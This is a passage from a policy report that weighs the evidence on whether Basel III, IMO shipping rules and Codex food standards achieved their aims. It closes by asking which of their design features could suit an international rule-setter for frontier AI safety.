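| **Loss on each of the 10 worst days** | $11 million | $100 million |
| **Loss on each of the next 15 days** | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Value at risk (99%)** | $10 million | $10 million |
| **Expected shortfall (97.5%)** | $10.4 million | $46 million |

Both portfolios look equally risky under the old measure, but B looks more than four times as risky as A under the new one. Banks with large trading businesses therefore have more at stake in the FRTB than banks that mostly make loans, and they must collect much more data to use their own models.

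### What the dashboard shows

The Basel Committee (2025) reported how many of its members had the final rules in force at the end of September 2025, almost three years after the due date:

| Rules | Share of members with the rules in force |
|---|---|
| **Credit risk, operational risk and output floor** | About 80% |
| **CVA** | Nearly 70% |
| **Market risk (FRTB)** | Nearly 40% |

These shares are out of 27 jurisdictions, because the Committee no longer updates Russia's entry. The EU and its eight member countries on the Committee make up nine of them, or a third. The final standards took effect in more than 40% of jurisdictions during the year to September 2025, mostly because one EU law started to apply in January 2025. A single EU decision can therefore greatly change how punctual the whole membership looks.

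The count also gives Luxembourg the same weight as the United States. The missing fifth included the United States and Britain, which together are home to 11 of the world's most systemically important banks. The dashboard shows who is late, but its percentages are a poor guide to how much of the world's banking the rules cover.

### Europe's versions

The EU and Britain both started late and gave their banks until 2030 to reach the full output floor. The table gives the floor for each year as a percentage of the standardized figure:

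| | Basel | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | 60% | 50% | – |
| **2026** | 65% | 55% | – |
| **2027** | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| **2028** | 72.5% | 65% | 65% |
| **2029** | 72.5% | 70% | 70% |
| **2030** | 72.5% | 72.5% | 72.5% |

A bank might have risk-weighted assets of $100 billion under the standardized approach but less than $65 billion under its own models. In 2028, the Basel timetable would require it to count at least $72.5 billion, while the EU and Britain would require only $65 billion. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, the bank would need $600 million less capital in the EU or Britain than under the Basel timetable.

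The EU also made the floor easier to meet. Most European companies have no credit rating, and under the standardized approach a loan to a large unrated company generally has a risk weight of 100%. Until the end of 2032, EU banks may use 65% instead when they calculate the floor, if they estimate the company's probability of default at 0.5% or less. For a $100 million loan, this lowers the amount that counts towards the full floor from $72.5 million to $47.1 million.

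European officials feared that banks would otherwise charge safe companies more just because those companies had never paid for a rating. That concern is reasonable, but the solution partly defeats the purpose of the floor, because the lower weight depends on the bank's own estimate. The RCAP handbook counts changes that apply only to the floor calculation as gaps in the output floor, so this concession should affect that component of the EU's next grade.

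The EU postponed the FRTB capital requirements for market risk twice, from 2025 to 2026 and then to January 2027, and later softened them for three years. Britain plans to apply most of its version of final Basel III from January 2027, but has given banks another year before the new rules on their own market risk models apply.

### The American reversal

In July 2023 American regulators proposed rules that would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 16% overall. The proposal was in some respects stricter than Basel, because it would have stopped banks from using their own models for credit risk altogether. Banks campaigned against it, arguing among other things that it went beyond both the international standard and the European version. In September 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision outlined a weaker plan, but the regulators never issued it.

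New leaders at the agencies started again. According to the Federal Reserve's *Open Board Meeting Transcript* (2026), the March 19, 2026 meeting opened with a statement that the post-crisis rules had made banks substantially more resilient but that parts of them "may warrant recalibration". The Board then considered proposals that would lower capital requirements.

Gayed's investment newsletter *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital* (2026) describes the main changes. The largest banks would calculate one set of risk-based ratios instead of two. The market risk rules would apply to banks with at least $5 billion in trading assets and liabilities, up from $1 billion. The agencies estimated that a companion proposal would cut core capital requirements by 4.3% at the banking subsidiaries of large regional groups and by 7.1% at banks with less than $100 billion in assets. The regional groups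 would also have to start counting unrealized gains and losses on some securities in their capital, which would bring them closer to Basel.

The largest American banks have had to meet the minimum capital requirement under both the standardized and the model-based rules, which works much like an output floor of 100%. If they move to one calculation that doesn't use credit models, the output floor would have hardly anything left to limit. The United States would then be stricter than Basel on credit models, but under the RCAP method this could not offset gaps elsewhere.

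The cuts for small banks may not affect the American grade much either, because reviewers concentrate on internationally active banks. A country can weaken its rules for thousands of domestic lenders and still be graded compliant. The EU applies the standards even to small banks that the Basel Committee never meant them to cover, but this does not raise its grade.

On December 1, 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The Board scheduled the vote for December 10, according to Gayed, so it had not taken place by December 6. The Federal Reserve is working on the rules jointly with two other bank regulators, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

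### Waiting for one another

On May 12, 2025, the heads of the Committee's member institutions unanimously repeated that they expected to implement Basel III "in full, consistently and as soon as possible". A month later the European Commission decided to postpone the FRTB a second time, and in July British regulators proposed the extra year for market risk models.

Britain and the EU had already cited the United States when postponing their own rules. In January 2025, Britain moved its start date from 2026 to 2027, and its regulator cited uncertainty about American timing, along with competitiveness and growth. The European Commission justified its postponements with delays elsewhere, including in Britain and the United States. Under EU law, if other countries depart significantly from the market risk standard, the Commission can postpone the European rules by up to two years or soften them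 for up to three.

This clause makes sense for the EU, whose banks compete with American ones for the same trading clients. But each postponement strengthens the case for the next. A British regulator can point to the American delay, the Commission can then point to both, and American banks can object that their competitors in Europe face softer rules. The dashboard, which is meant to embarrass latecomers, makes this easier by giving every member an official record of who else is late.

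Competition may explain why the market risk rules are so far behind the credit risk rules. A bank can book a derivative in London, Paris or New York, so a difference in capital rules can move the business, while a home loan in Lyon will probably come from a French bank whatever the US rules are. Cost and complexity may also explain the delay, since the FRTB requires new data and systems that many banks did not have. The two explanations are hard to separate because the few banks with the largest trading businesses also have the most complicated models.

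### When peer pressure works

Peer pressure is most likely to work when regulators can fix a gap themselves and gain little from keeping it. A missing definition or an outdated formula takes a supervisor some work to correct, while a low grade would be embarrassing in front of colleagues. The cut-off date gives the supervisor a deadline. By December 2014 every other member the Committee had reviewed had a better overall grade than the EU. But some of these countries may have followed Basel closely for other reasons, such as reassuring foreign investors, so their grades cannot be credited entirely to the reviews.

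Peer review works badly when a legislature has chosen to depart from the standard. The European Parliament and EU governments wrote the CVA exemption into law, and Congress barred the use of credit ratings. These lawmakers don't answer to the Basel Committee, and a grade that few voters have heard of is a weak argument against a benefit for local companies. Large members also have less to fear from a bad grade, because other countries' banks can't avoid doing business in their markets.

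Another weakness is that the reviews come late. The Committee expects to publish its reviews of EU and American rules on risk-weighted assets in the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after members agreed on most of the reforms. By then the authorities in both places will have spent years defending their versions at home, and banks will have built their systems around those versions.

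The 2025 handbook partly addresses this. A member that has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by January 1, 2028 will automatically appear on the BIS website as non-compliant. The reviewers will also count transitional relief that goes beyond Basel's and measure its effect on that date, when the EU's output floor will still be at 65% and its softer market risk rules should still apply. But once a late member publishes its rules, even if they don't yet apply to banks, the website will show its grade as "to be determined" until the review is complete.

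A final American rule would remove the main reason Britain and the EU have given for waiting. It might not bring the three versions closer, because European banks could cite lower American requirements to argue for lower requirements for themselves.

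## What the standards have measurably achieved

Tankers spill far less oil than they did in the 1970s, fewer ships sink, and large banks hold about twice as much capital relative to their risks as in 2011. International standards probably contributed to all three, but researchers have isolated the effects of only a few rules. The evidence is strongest for the limits on sulphur in ships' fuel and for double hulls. It is weak for the ISM Code on safety management, and nobody knows how many illnesses Codex has prevented.

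### Oil spills since 1970

ITOPF advises shipowners and their insurers on oil spills. Its *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026) counts only accidental spills of at least 7 tonnes, because records of smaller ones are too incomplete.

| | Spills of 7–700 tonnes, per year | Spills over 700 tonnes, per year | Oil lost per year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1970s** | 54.3 | 24.5 | 319,500 |
| **1980s** | 36.0 | 9.4 | 117,500 |
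| **1990s** | 28.1 | 7.7 | 113,400 |
| **2000s** | 14.9 | 3.2 | 19,600 |
| **2010s** | 4.5 | 1.8 | 16,400 |
| **2020–25** | 4.8 | 2.3 | 7,000 |

Meanwhile, tanker cargo grew from about 1.4 billion tonnes in 1970 to 2.8 billion in 2010, according to UNCTAD figures that include gas. Tankers therefore lost roughly 200 grams of oil for every tonne they carried in the 1970s and about 6 grams in the 2010s.

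The number of spills is a better measure of progress than the tonnage, because one accident can account for most of a decade's total. The tanker *Sanchi* lost 113,000 tonnes off Shanghai in 2018, about 70% of the total for the 2010s. The number of spills has not fallen since 2010, and the six large spills in 2024 were the most in any year since 1997.

Large spills fell from 32 in 1979 to 4 in 1982, but MARPOL took effect only in October 1983. They averaged about nine a year both from 1980 to 1983 and for the rest of the decade. Shipyards had begun building tankers to the new rules before 1983, so MARPOL may have contributed to the early fall. But oil shipments also fell in the early 1980s, and new international rules on avoiding collisions had applied since 1977.

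ITOPF's figures also leave out the oil that crews discharged on purpose when they washed tanks or emptied ballast. The US National Academies estimated these discharges at about 1.1 million tonnes a year in the early 1970s and about 160,000 tonnes at the end of the 1980s. Nobody measured them directly, so both figures are rough.

*Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell, 1994) offers good evidence that the treaty caused part of that fall. Mitchell compared two kinds of rule aimed at the same pollution. Many crews ignored limits on how much oil they could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, but owners almost always fitted the separate ballast tanks that MARPOL required on new tankers. The tanks cost money and took up cargo space, so owners had little commercial reason to fit them without a rule.

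### What double hulls contributed

Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, studied individual accidents that the US Coast Guard investigated from 2001 to 2008. Because many accidents spill no oil, they used a tobit regression, which suits data with many zeros. A double hull reduced the average spill by 62% for tanker ships and by 20% for tank barges.

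Comparing individual accidents is much more convincing than comparing decades, because ships with and without double hulls operated in the same years under the same laws. But the double-hull ships were also newer and may have had better crews or equipment. The study also covers only ships that had already had an accident. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that monitors the oil trade in the Alaskan sound where the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground, points out that a double hull makes a spill smaller but does not prevent the accident.

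Something else must therefore explain the drop in accidents that cause spills. The National Academies found that double hulls could not have caused the fall in American spills between 1991 and 1995, because US law did not start forcing single-hull tankers out until 1995. They credited other changes, including owners' fear of liability, stricter checks by ports and classification societies, and inspections by the companies that chartered the ships.

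Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to separate these causes by modelling the yearly number of spills in American waters from 1976 to 2004, allowing for the amount of oil shipped, the number and size of tankers, and the oil price. After the Oil Pollution Act took effect, there were about 63% fewer spills each year of more than 10,000 gallons than the other factors would predict, not counting any effect of double hulls. They attribute this to the Act's other measures, such as higher liability and better inspections. Double hulls reduced spills further in three of their four main models.

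The 63% figure is less certain than it looks. The model counts any change that began around 1991 as an effect of the Act unless the other variables account for it, and it uses only 29 yearly observations. Homan and Steiner had both worked for the Coast Guard, which wrote the detailed rules under the Act. If they are right, most of the credit belongs to American liability law, not to the IMO.

The double-hull rule was also fairly cheap. The National Academies estimated in 1998 that replacing about 3,000 single-hull tankers with double-hull ones and running them for 20 years would cost about $30 billion more than using new single-hull tankers, or about 10 cents per barrel of oil. But some early designs reduced the benefit. More than half of the smaller double-hull tankers had a single cargo tank across the full width of the ship, a layout that would lose about twice as much oil in an average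 accident as divided tanks.

### The 2020 sulphur limit

On January 1, 2020, the IMO lowered the limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5% outside the areas that already had stricter limits. Shipowners can keep burning high-sulphur fuel if they fit a scrubber. The IMO expected the change to cut ships' sulphur oxide emissions by 77%, or about 8.5 million tonnes a year.

Satellites can detect part of the effect, because sulphur particles from a ship's funnel brighten the clouds above it and leave visible tracks. *Shipping regulations lead to large reduction in cloud perturbations* (Watson-Parris et al., 2022) reports about 25% fewer tracks after emissions had fallen by about 80%. Tracks fell by less than emissions because a small amount of sulphur can be enough to make one. The pandemic also reduced shipping in 2020, but by far too little to explain an 80% cut.

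Measurements from an earlier, regional limit are more direct. In January 2015 the limit on sulphur in ship fuel fell from 1% to 0.1% in the English Channel and other northern European waters. *Attribution of atmospheric sulfur dioxide over the English Channel to dimethyl sulfide and changing ship emissions* (Yang, Bell and colleagues, 2016) measured the air on the coast near Plymouth and found that sulphur dioxide from ships fell to about a third of its previous level within a year. No other cause is likely to have produced such a sudden change on that date.

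The number of deaths avoided is much less certain, because deaths from ship exhaust can't be identified from death certificates. Before the limit took effect, Sofiev, Winebrake and colleagues (2018) estimated in *Cleaner fuels for ships provide public health benefits with climate tradeoffs* that it would reduce early deaths from ship pollution by about 34%, from roughly 400,000 a year to 270,000. They modelled how the pollution would spread, then applied death rates from other research on fine particles. The estimate would be wrong if those rates don't hold for sulphur particles.

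The limit also removed some of the cooling that had hidden part of the warming from greenhouse gases, because sulfur particles from ship exhaust brighten clouds, which then reflect more sunlight. Yuan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Abrupt reduction in shipping emission as an inadvertent geoengineering termination shock*, estimated that this could warm the planet by about 0.16°C within seven years. Yoshioka, Grosvenor and colleagues (2024), in *Warming effects of reduced sulfur emissions from shipping*, estimated about 0.04°C over three decades. The estimates differ so much mainly because scientists disagree about how strongly the particles affect clouds. Even the smaller amount of warming is a real drawback of the rule, though cutting greenhouse gases could offset it without bringing the pollution back.

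### Ship losses

The global fleet lost more than 200 ships a year in the 1990s, according to Allianz Commercial's *Safety and Shipping Review 2025*. The 2026 edition gives average annual losses of 111 ships for 2016–20 and 70 for 2021–25. The figures cover ships over 100 gross tonnage.

The long-term fall is large enough to be real, but the latest figures are unreliable. In Allianz Commercial's *Shipping losses hit all-time low despite increasing risks for the whole sector* (2024), the insurer announced a record low for 2023. It announced another low figure the next year, and later raised both sharply:

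| Year of loss | First figure | Figure in the 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| **2023** | 26 | 56 |
| **2024** | 27 | 79 |
| **2025** | 43 | – |

The count of 43 losses for 2025 will probably rise, because insurers can take more than a year to confirm that a ship is beyond repair. The company that supplies the data also added new sources in 2025 and found losses it had missed, many of them in non-English reports or among ships that trade only within one country. Nobody can tell how many losses the same methods would have found in the 1990s.

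SOLAS did not cause the whole fall either. About one in six of the ships lost since 2016 was a fishing vessel, and most SOLAS rules do not apply to fishing vessels. Better forecasts, satellite navigation and newer ships must also have helped, although some of that equipment is on board because SOLAS requires it.

Less severe accidents have not clearly declined. IMO's *Study on the effectiveness and effective implementation of the International Safety Management* (2024), which the IMO secretariat commissioned from four outside experts, shows that reported serious casualties rose from 2,773 in 2014 to 2,951 in 2023. The 6% increase could reflect a larger fleet or better reporting. Reported incidents then rose to 3,353 in 2024 and fell to 2,818 in 2025, so a comparison of two single years is weak evidence of a trend.

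### Accidents before and after the ISM Code

The most favorable evidence for the ISM Code comes from Greece. *Analysis of accidents in Greek shipping during the pre- and post-ISM period* (Tzannatos and Kokotos, 2009) examined official investigations of 268 accidents on Greek-flagged ships from 1993 to 2006. The share that investigators blamed on human error fell from 63.9% before the Code to 51.7% afterwards.

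A share can fall just because other kinds of accident become more common. Their percentages allow a rough calculation of the numbers, if the first period ended when the Code took effect in mid-1998:

| | Before the Code (about 5½ years) | After the Code (about 8½ years) |
|---|---|---|
| **Accidents from human error** | 76 | 77 |
| **Per year** | 13.8 | 9.1 |
| **Other accidents** | 43 | 72 |
| **Per year** | 7.8 | 8.5 |

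After the International Safety Management Code took effect, the yearly number of accidents from human error fell by about a third, while other accidents rose slightly. This is what one would expect if the Code had worked, since it covers how people run a ship, not the ship's structure. But Tzannatos and Kokotos do not adjust for the size of the Greek fleet, and the change in the share of accidents caused by human error is only just statistically significant.

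The results by ship type raise a further doubt about the Code's effect. Nearly all of the improvement was on tankers and passenger ferries, where human error's share fell from 84% to 55%. On other ships it hardly changed, from 49.3% to 48.7%, even though more than half of the accidents in this group involved bulk carriers, which had to follow the Code from the same date as tankers. Oil companies were also inspecting the tankers they hired, which may have caused part of the improvement.

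*A validation study of ISM Code's continual effectiveness* (Mok, D'agostini and Ryoo, 2023) includes the comparison group that the Greek study lacked. It compares South Korea's merchant ships with its fishing boats, which are exempt from the Code, from 1989 to 2020. Merchant ships averaged 143 accidents a year before the Code and 127 in the last eight years of the study, a difference that could be due to chance. Their trend was still better than that of fishing boats.

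Fishing boats are a poor comparison, though, because they do different work and Korea's fishing industry changed greatly over those three decades. Mok and colleagues also ranked the years in each period by their accident figures and paired them by rank, worst with worst. This makes the differences between periods look more consistent than they were and overstates their statistical significance. They also found that serious accidents in the world merchant fleet fell significantly from 1997 to 2020, after adjusting for the fleet's growth, but they had no comparison group for this result.

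Interviews suggest one reason why the Code may have achieved less than hoped. *The effectiveness of the ISM Code* (Bhattacharya, 2012) studied two tanker companies, where managers considered their safety systems robust but seafarers credited their own experience and found the written procedures too generic. The IMO's experts describe similar complaints from Finland and Norway about paperwork that did not match the work on board. They judge most studies of the Code's benefits inconclusive. They also cite ship managers' association figures on deaths and injuries from falls, enclosed spaces and lifeboats, everyday dangers that a good safety system should reduce. The figures show no noticeable decline between 2013 and 2023.

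### Bank capital since 2011

The Basel Committee's *Basel III Monitoring Report* (2026) covers 101 large international banks. The table compares its figures for June 2025 with those for June 2011. Most of the 2011 figures come from the Committee's first such report. The set of banks and the definition of the leverage ratio have changed somewhat since then.

| | June 2011 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
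| **Common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets** | 7.1% | 13.9% |
| **Common equity** | €1,203 billion | €3,029 billion |
| **Leverage ratio** | About 3.5% | 6.1% |
| **Shortfall against Basel III minimums and buffers** | €486 billion | None |

Banks raised their ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets by adding capital, not by reducing those assets. Common equity grew to about 2.5 times its former level while the ratio roughly doubled, so risk-weighted assets must have grown by about a quarter. The rise in the leverage ratio also points to added capital.

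It is harder to say how much of that capital banks raised because of Basel III. After the crisis, investors and credit rating agencies also wanted safer banks, and American and European supervisors ran stress tests that forced some banks to raise capital. The average bank holds far more than Basel's 4.5% minimum, partly because of Basel's additional buffers, but also because of national requirements and the bank's own caution.

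In December 2022 the Committee published its *Evaluation of the impact and efficacy of the Basel III reforms*. It found that banks had become more resilient, and it found no considerable evidence of harm to lending or to banks' cost of capital. The evaluation compared banks that the reforms affected more with those they affected less, which is better than a before-and-after comparison. But the Committee was judging its own work, and the most affected banks were often the weakest after the crisis, so investors would probably have pressed them hardest to improve even without the reforms.

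A European case came closer to an experiment. In 2011 the European Banking Authority told a group of large banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by June 2012. It chose them by their size within each country, so some exempt banks were as large as banks elsewhere that had to comply. In *Banks Response to Higher Capital Requirements*, Gropp, Mosk and colleagues (2019) found that the chosen banks raised their ratios by cutting lending and other risky assets, not by raising more capital. A capital requirement can thus raise banks' ratios but reduce their lending, at least when they have only months to comply.

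### Whether more capital prevents failures

*How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?* (Berger and Bouwman, 2013) followed American banks from 1984 to 2010. Small banks with more capital were more likely to survive whether or not there was a crisis, while capital helped medium and large banks mainly during banking crises. Cautious managers may both hold more capital and make safer loans, so capital itself may not explain the whole difference.

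*Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2021) found that across 17 advanced economies since 1870, higher capital ratios did not make a banking crisis less likely. But economies recovered faster from a crisis if their banks had entered it with more capital. The two studies are compatible if capital helps one bank outlast another but does little to stop the lending booms and panics that bring down many banks at once.

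### The bank failures of 2023

Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements until its sale in March 2023. At the end of 2022 its common equity ratio was 14.1%, slightly above the 2025 average for large banks, and it had more liquid assets than the rules required. But customers had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses, and withdrew about 138 billion Swiss francs of deposits in the last three months of 2022. The Swiss authorities arranged the bank's sale to UBS for 3 billion francs, although its accounts had shown equity of about 45 billion.

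Capital ratios could not have predicted this, because they record past losses and don't measure whether a bank can still earn a profit. Capital may still have limited the damage. Depositors lost nothing, and the authorities wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds designed partly to absorb losses. But the government had to provide large guarantees, which the post-crisis reforms were supposed to make unnecessary.

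Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in the same month, is a weaker test of Basel III because the United States had exempted similar banks from parts of the standard. The bank had $209 billion in assets, and it did not have to meet the liquidity coverage ratio or count unrealized losses on the bonds it held for sale. The Federal Reserve later estimated that it would have missed the full liquidity requirement by about 9% in December 2022.

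Applying all of Basel III might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. Deducting the losses on bonds held for sale would have left its common equity ratio above 10%. Its loss on bonds that it planned to hold until they matured was much larger, at about $15 billion, and exceeded its core capital, but Basel III does not require banks to deduct such losses. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, 2023, and tried to withdraw about $100 billion the next day, together over 80% of the bank's deposits. Basel III's liquidity rule assumes that companies withdraw at most 40% of their ordinary deposits in a month.

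The full rules would probably have forced Silicon Valley Bank to deal with its problems sooner. But both failures suggest that the standards protect banks better against bad loans than against a sudden loss of confidence.

### Why nobody knows how much illness Codex prevents

There is no full record of which countries apply Codex texts, so researchers can't readily compare illness in countries that apply them with illness in countries that don't. National inspectors and food companies also affect illness at least as much as the texts do. Illnesses are hard to count because most people with food poisoning never see a doctor. American health officials estimated in 2011 that there were about 29 cases of *Salmonella* infection in total for every case confirmed by a laboratory.

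In its first global estimates, published in 2015, the WHO estimated that contaminated food made 600 million people ill in 2010 (with an uncertainty range of 420 million to 960 million) and killed 420,000. One year's estimate can't show a trend, and even a reliable trend would not show what caused it, since clean water, refrigeration and medical care also affect how many people fall ill or die.

Most of the illnesses were diarrhoea caused by bacteria, viruses and parasites, whereas most of Codex's numerical limits are for chemicals. Harm from a chemical residue may take decades to appear and looks the same as disease from other causes. If a pesticide limit prevented a few cancers in a country of 50 million people, the effect would not be detectable in health statistics.

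Researchers can sometimes measure the effect of a national rule that uses the same method as a Codex text. In 2002, the United States began requiring juice makers to use HACCP, the system of critical control points. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The Economic Impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP Rule*, estimated that this prevented roughly 460 to 510 illnesses a year. The result supports the method but is weak evidence of Codex's own effect, because HACCP began in the United States, which might have required it without Codex.

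There is more research on trade, but the findings conflict. Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh (2001), in *Saving Two in a Billion*, examined the EU's limits for aflatoxin, a cancer-causing poison produced by mould, which were stricter than those of Codex. They predicted that, compared with the Codex limits, the EU limits would cut African exports of cereals, nuts and dried fruit to Europe by 64%, or $670 million a year, and prevent about 1.4 deaths a year per billion people. Xiong and Beghin (2012), in *Does European Aflatoxin Regulation Hurt Groundnut Exporters from Africa?*, studied trade after the EU tightened its rules and found no significant effect on African groundnut exports. They attributed the exporters' difficulties mainly to problems at home.

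*Food Standards and Exports* (Mangelsdorf, Portugal-Perez and Wilson, 2012) found that Chinese food exports grew more when China's standards matched international ones. Exporters may have pressed for international standards in products they already sold well abroad, so strong exports could partly explain why China adopted those standards.

### Why it is hard to credit a standard

A worldwide standard leaves few ships, banks or farms outside it for comparison. The best studies use rules that applied unevenly, such as a stricter sulphur limit in one sea or a capital requirement for only some banks. When a rule applies to everyone at once, researchers can only compare the periods before and after it, and much else changes between them. Governments also tend to adopt rules after a disaster, when companies are already becoming more careful and the next few years would probably have been better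 anyway.

Disasters are also so rare that the number in a given year can rise or fall sharply by chance. Tankers averaged two large spills a year from 2010 to 2025. Even if the risk never changed and the spills were independent, there would be about a 23% chance of six or more large spills in at least one of those 16 years. The six spills of 2024 are therefore weak evidence that tankers have become more dangerous. Large bank failures are rarer still, so a decade without one would not prove that Basel III works.

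Late reports made recent ship losses look lower than they were, while better reporting of minor accidents can make safety seem to worsen when it has not. Because the ISM Code requires companies to report accidents, it may increase the number recorded even if fewer occur.

The table ranks the main claims by how well the evidence supports them. A low rank means the effect is unproven, not that it is small.

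| Claim | Evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Sulphur limits cut ships' sulphur pollution** | Strong | Sudden fall on a known date, with few other explanations |
| **Double hulls make spills smaller** | Fairly strong | Comparison of individual accidents, but only in American data |
| **MARPOL cut deliberate oil discharges** | Fairly strong | Owners fitted costly tanks they had little other reason to buy, but discharges are estimates |
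| **The 2020 sulphur limit saves over 100,000 lives a year** | Moderate | Well-founded models, but no direct count |
| **Basel III raised bank capital** | Moderate | Large increase, but markets and national rules pushed the same way |
| **More capital makes banking crises less harmful** | Moderate | Long historical record, but no experiment |
| **Codex standards increase trade** | Mixed | Studies disagree |
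| **The ISM Code reduced accidents** | Weak | Poor comparison groups and conflicting results |
| **Codex reduced foodborne illness** | Almost none | Nobody has measured it |

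## Which design features would suit an AI safety rule-setter

No worldwide body sets safety rules for frontier AI, the general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and found that many called for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They listed Codex and the IMO's work on ship registration among the promising examples that few people had explored.

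None of the three bodies is a good template as a whole. AI changes too fast for the IMO's usual timetable, expert advisers like those Codex uses would need access to secret models, and Basel's peer pressure is weakest against the large states that matter most. Some of their features could still work for AI, but mostly under conditions that governments do not yet meet.

### What researchers have proposed

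*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) borrows most directly from the IMO. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each country had adopted minimum standards and could enforce them, much as the IMO audits its members. Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to those countries. The plan also draws on the UN's civil aviation agency (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries with weak controls.

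In one version, national regulators would license every model whose training takes more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the companies that train such models, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A data center could not rent computing power to an unlicensed company. To be certified, a country might also have to write the trade restrictions into its own law. Governments usually hesitate to punish a violator and hope that others will do it, but under this plan the punishment would be automatic unless a government changed its law. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could collapse if a few key markets left.

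In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) propose an organization that would set standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A separate commission would assess the science, much as Codex separates scientific assessment from standard-setting. Ho and colleagues doubt that such standards could keep up with AI, and they are unsure how to get states to join.

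In a chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Christina Skinner examines the Basel Committee, FATF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators. She finds that bodies without legal force adapt faster than treaty organizations and can still press members through peer review. But no legislature authorized them, and outsiders can't easily learn who sits in their working groups, which makes it easier for special interests to capture them.

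Financial bodies have since taken up AI, mainly as a threat to finance. In May 2026 Basel Committee members noted that malicious use of frontier models could change the speed and scale of cyber incidents at banks. In August the FSB published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, urging governments to support "safe and responsible model release" as a priority. The FSB can press finance ministries and central banks, but it does not supervise AI developers.

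Two proposals from 2025 would build on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend a treaty under which a network of these institutes would oversee audits of the largest models and could pause their development. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests harmonizing standards through the institutes. Both plans give technical agencies a central role, as the Basel Committee does. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from a program with leaders in Beijing and Cambridge, instead favors a system centered on the United Nations, which would be closer to the IMO.

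Critics object that AI is too different from older technologies for such borrowing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists their main objections to using nuclear governance as a model: AI has uses throughout the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its risks. Several of these objections also apply to comparisons with food, ships and banks. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when a policy would not transfer, because the reasons it would fail are informative.

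### How frontier AI differs from food, ships and banks

Codex standards apply to a great many farms and food companies, and IMO rules to tens of thousands of ships. Only a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, can build frontier models, so a regulator could know every one and supervise them closely. But those companies also have much of the expertise needed to write the standards.

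Models are also easy to copy. Anyone who steals or downloads a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can run copies in many countries at once. A port state can detain an unsafe ship, but nobody can recall those copies. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many more people can use a dangerous model than could build one.

An AI safety rule-setter would have to rely mainly on tests of what models can do, because accident records are a poor guide to the worst risks. In shipping, governments wrote many rules after disasters and could later check whether spills fell. For AI, the World Internet Conference report counts about 400 incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, but these figures include privacy and transparency problems as well as safety failures. They are also little help in judging the risk of rare disasters, such as a terrorist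 using a model to make a biological weapon.

Finally, governments want powerful AI for themselves. The major powers broadly agree on aviation safety and on keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, as Trager and colleagues point out, but they might use AI inspections to learn what a rival's companies can do. The plan therefore leaves the inspection of companies to their home governments unless a government asks for help. It also leaves out military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons for secrecy.

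### How far AI moves during one amendment

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Under tacit acceptance, an amendment to a MARPOL annex takes at least 16 months to go from adoption to entry into force:

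**16 ÷ 3.6 = 4.44 doublings, and 2^4.44 = about 22**

METR puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. If the trend held, a rule that governments adopted for such models could take effect when models were able to do tasks of about 590 hours, or nearly fifteen working weeks.

Scholefield and colleagues describe two faster timetables. Heim and Koessler suggested revising thresholds as often as every couple of months, and a draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil calls for a review at least once a year. The table compares both with the IMO and Codex timetables.

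| Procedure | Months | Doublings | Rise in time horizon if the trend held |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Review every two months** | 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| **Annual review** | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| **MARPOL amendment, after adoption** | 16 | 4.4 | 22 times |
| **MARPOL amendment, with six months' circulation** | 22 | 6.1 | About 70 times |
| **Average Codex standard** | 50 | 14 | About 16,000 times |

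The Codex figure assumes that the trend will last four years, which nobody can count on. Danger also does not rise in proportion to a model's time horizon. But even if the doubling time were twice as long, models' time horizons would grow nearly fivefold during the 16 months.

A fixed limit on computing power would become outdated. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Ho and colleagues cite estimates from before 2023 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, it falls by a factor of 4.6 in 16 months, so a developer could then match the performance of a model trained at the EU threshold with about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the limit. A fixed list of tests would also become outdated, because new models may have dangerous abilities that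 the tests don't cover.

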